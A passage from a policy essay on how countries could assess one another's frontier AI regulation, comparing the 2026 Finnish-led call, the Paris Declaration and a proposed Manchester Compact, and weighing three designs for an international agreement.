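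Aviation is an easier case, though. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers largely want the same thing from air safety, whereas in AI they may see each inspection as a chance to learn what the other side's companies can do. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give them more influence over their own assessments.

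Assessing only a narrow list of outcomes would also help. Clingendael notes that China's rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". No democracy could find that equivalent to its own law, but it wouldn't have to, because an assessment could leave censorship aside and cover only whether a country stops its developers from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons.

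If either country still refused, others could assess it from public documents. They would learn something about its laws, but very little about how it enforced them.

### The declarations of 2026

Governments have begun to discuss an agreement, but none of the texts so far sets up an assessment. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds". The European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France,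 Japan and India had not signed.

France then hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call. Counts of its signatories differ because the list stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

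| | September call | Paris Declaration | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Published, open to more leaders | Signed, open to more signatories | A British proposal for 2027 |
| **Countries** | 21, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and Spain, plus the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | None yet |
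| **Companies** | None | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, among others | None yet |
| **Notable absences** | The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India | The United States, China, Germany, the European Commission, Google and Meta | Not applicable |

The signatories of the Paris text promise to comply strictly with rigorous safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" leaves room for equivalence, because a country without its own AI standards could recognise another's. But the declaration has no procedure for deciding whether a standard is rigorous, so a government could recognise a weak one and still keep its promise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too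 weak.

Some of the other promises would give assessors useful material. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also saw value in classifying incidents the same way. The developers promised to have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which addresses dangers that market access can't.

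They agreed less clearly on checking one another. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy both list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian copy, which may be an earlier draft, omits the word.

The absence of the United States and China matters more than the wording, because a group without them could assess its own members but would leave out the home governments of most leading developers. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign. American companies signed, but they can't commit their government to supervising them.

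Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, which it will chair in 2027 and which includes both the United States and China. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced the proposed Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Independent checks" could mean anything from a company hiring its own auditor to a foreign team examining a regulator. Because the G20 works by consensus, the countries least willing to accept foreign examination could block it.

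### Three designs

Negotiators could rely on common units, on assessments, or on assessments that use a few shared measures. Two invented countries show how the results would differ. Country A's law covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its regulator has never inspected one. Country B has no compute threshold, but its regulator tests every powerful model before release and has stopped two.

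| Design | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| **Common units only**: each party must have a law covering models above 10^26 operations | Complies | In breach |
| **Assessments only**: each party judges the others against its own idea of the outcomes | Passes with some authorities and fails with others | Probably passes with most, but for different reasons |
| **Assessments with shared measures**: a central body judges each party, using common definitions and tests | Good rating for its law, poor rating for effectiveness | Good rating for effectiveness, if its test results hold up |

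Common units give the wrong answer here because they measure whom the law covers instead of what the regulator does. If an agreement relies on assessments alone, the result depends on who does the assessing, and a country that dislikes the result can fairly complain that nobody told it the criteria.

The third design needs only a few shared measures. Governments could use training compute to decide which models they must tell one another about, but not to judge whether those models are safe. A single definition of a serious incident, with reporting time counted from the same event everywhere, would let assessors compare how quickly developers report. The parties could also run the same tests on the same models, with an agreed number of attempts, since results for agents still vary too much for a pass at one institute to be conclusive.

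*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI products in general: each system would carry a machine-readable label with standard measures of bias, energy use and the origin of its data, while every country would keep its own legal limits. Those three measures would reveal little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, so regulators of frontier models would need different ones. But combining shared measures with national limits is a good approach, because governments can agree on how to report a number long before they agree on how high it may be.

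Wasi and colleagues also warn that large companies can capture technical standards and use them to burden smaller rivals. An AI agreement would be especially vulnerable to this, because the leading developers know the most about testing and would probably help write the tests. Developers may also train their models to do well on whatever the parties choose to measure. The central body would need to be able to replace a test quickly, without asking every parliament to ratify the change.

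The third design is the best of the three for countries willing to show one another how they enforce their rules. The one advantage of common units is that rivals can use them without much trust. Outsiders can estimate how many advanced chips a data centre holds from its purchases and electricity use, but they can't see whether a regulator is doing its job unless its government lets them. The United States and China might therefore agree to limit the size of training runs well before either lets foreign officials read its regulator's files.
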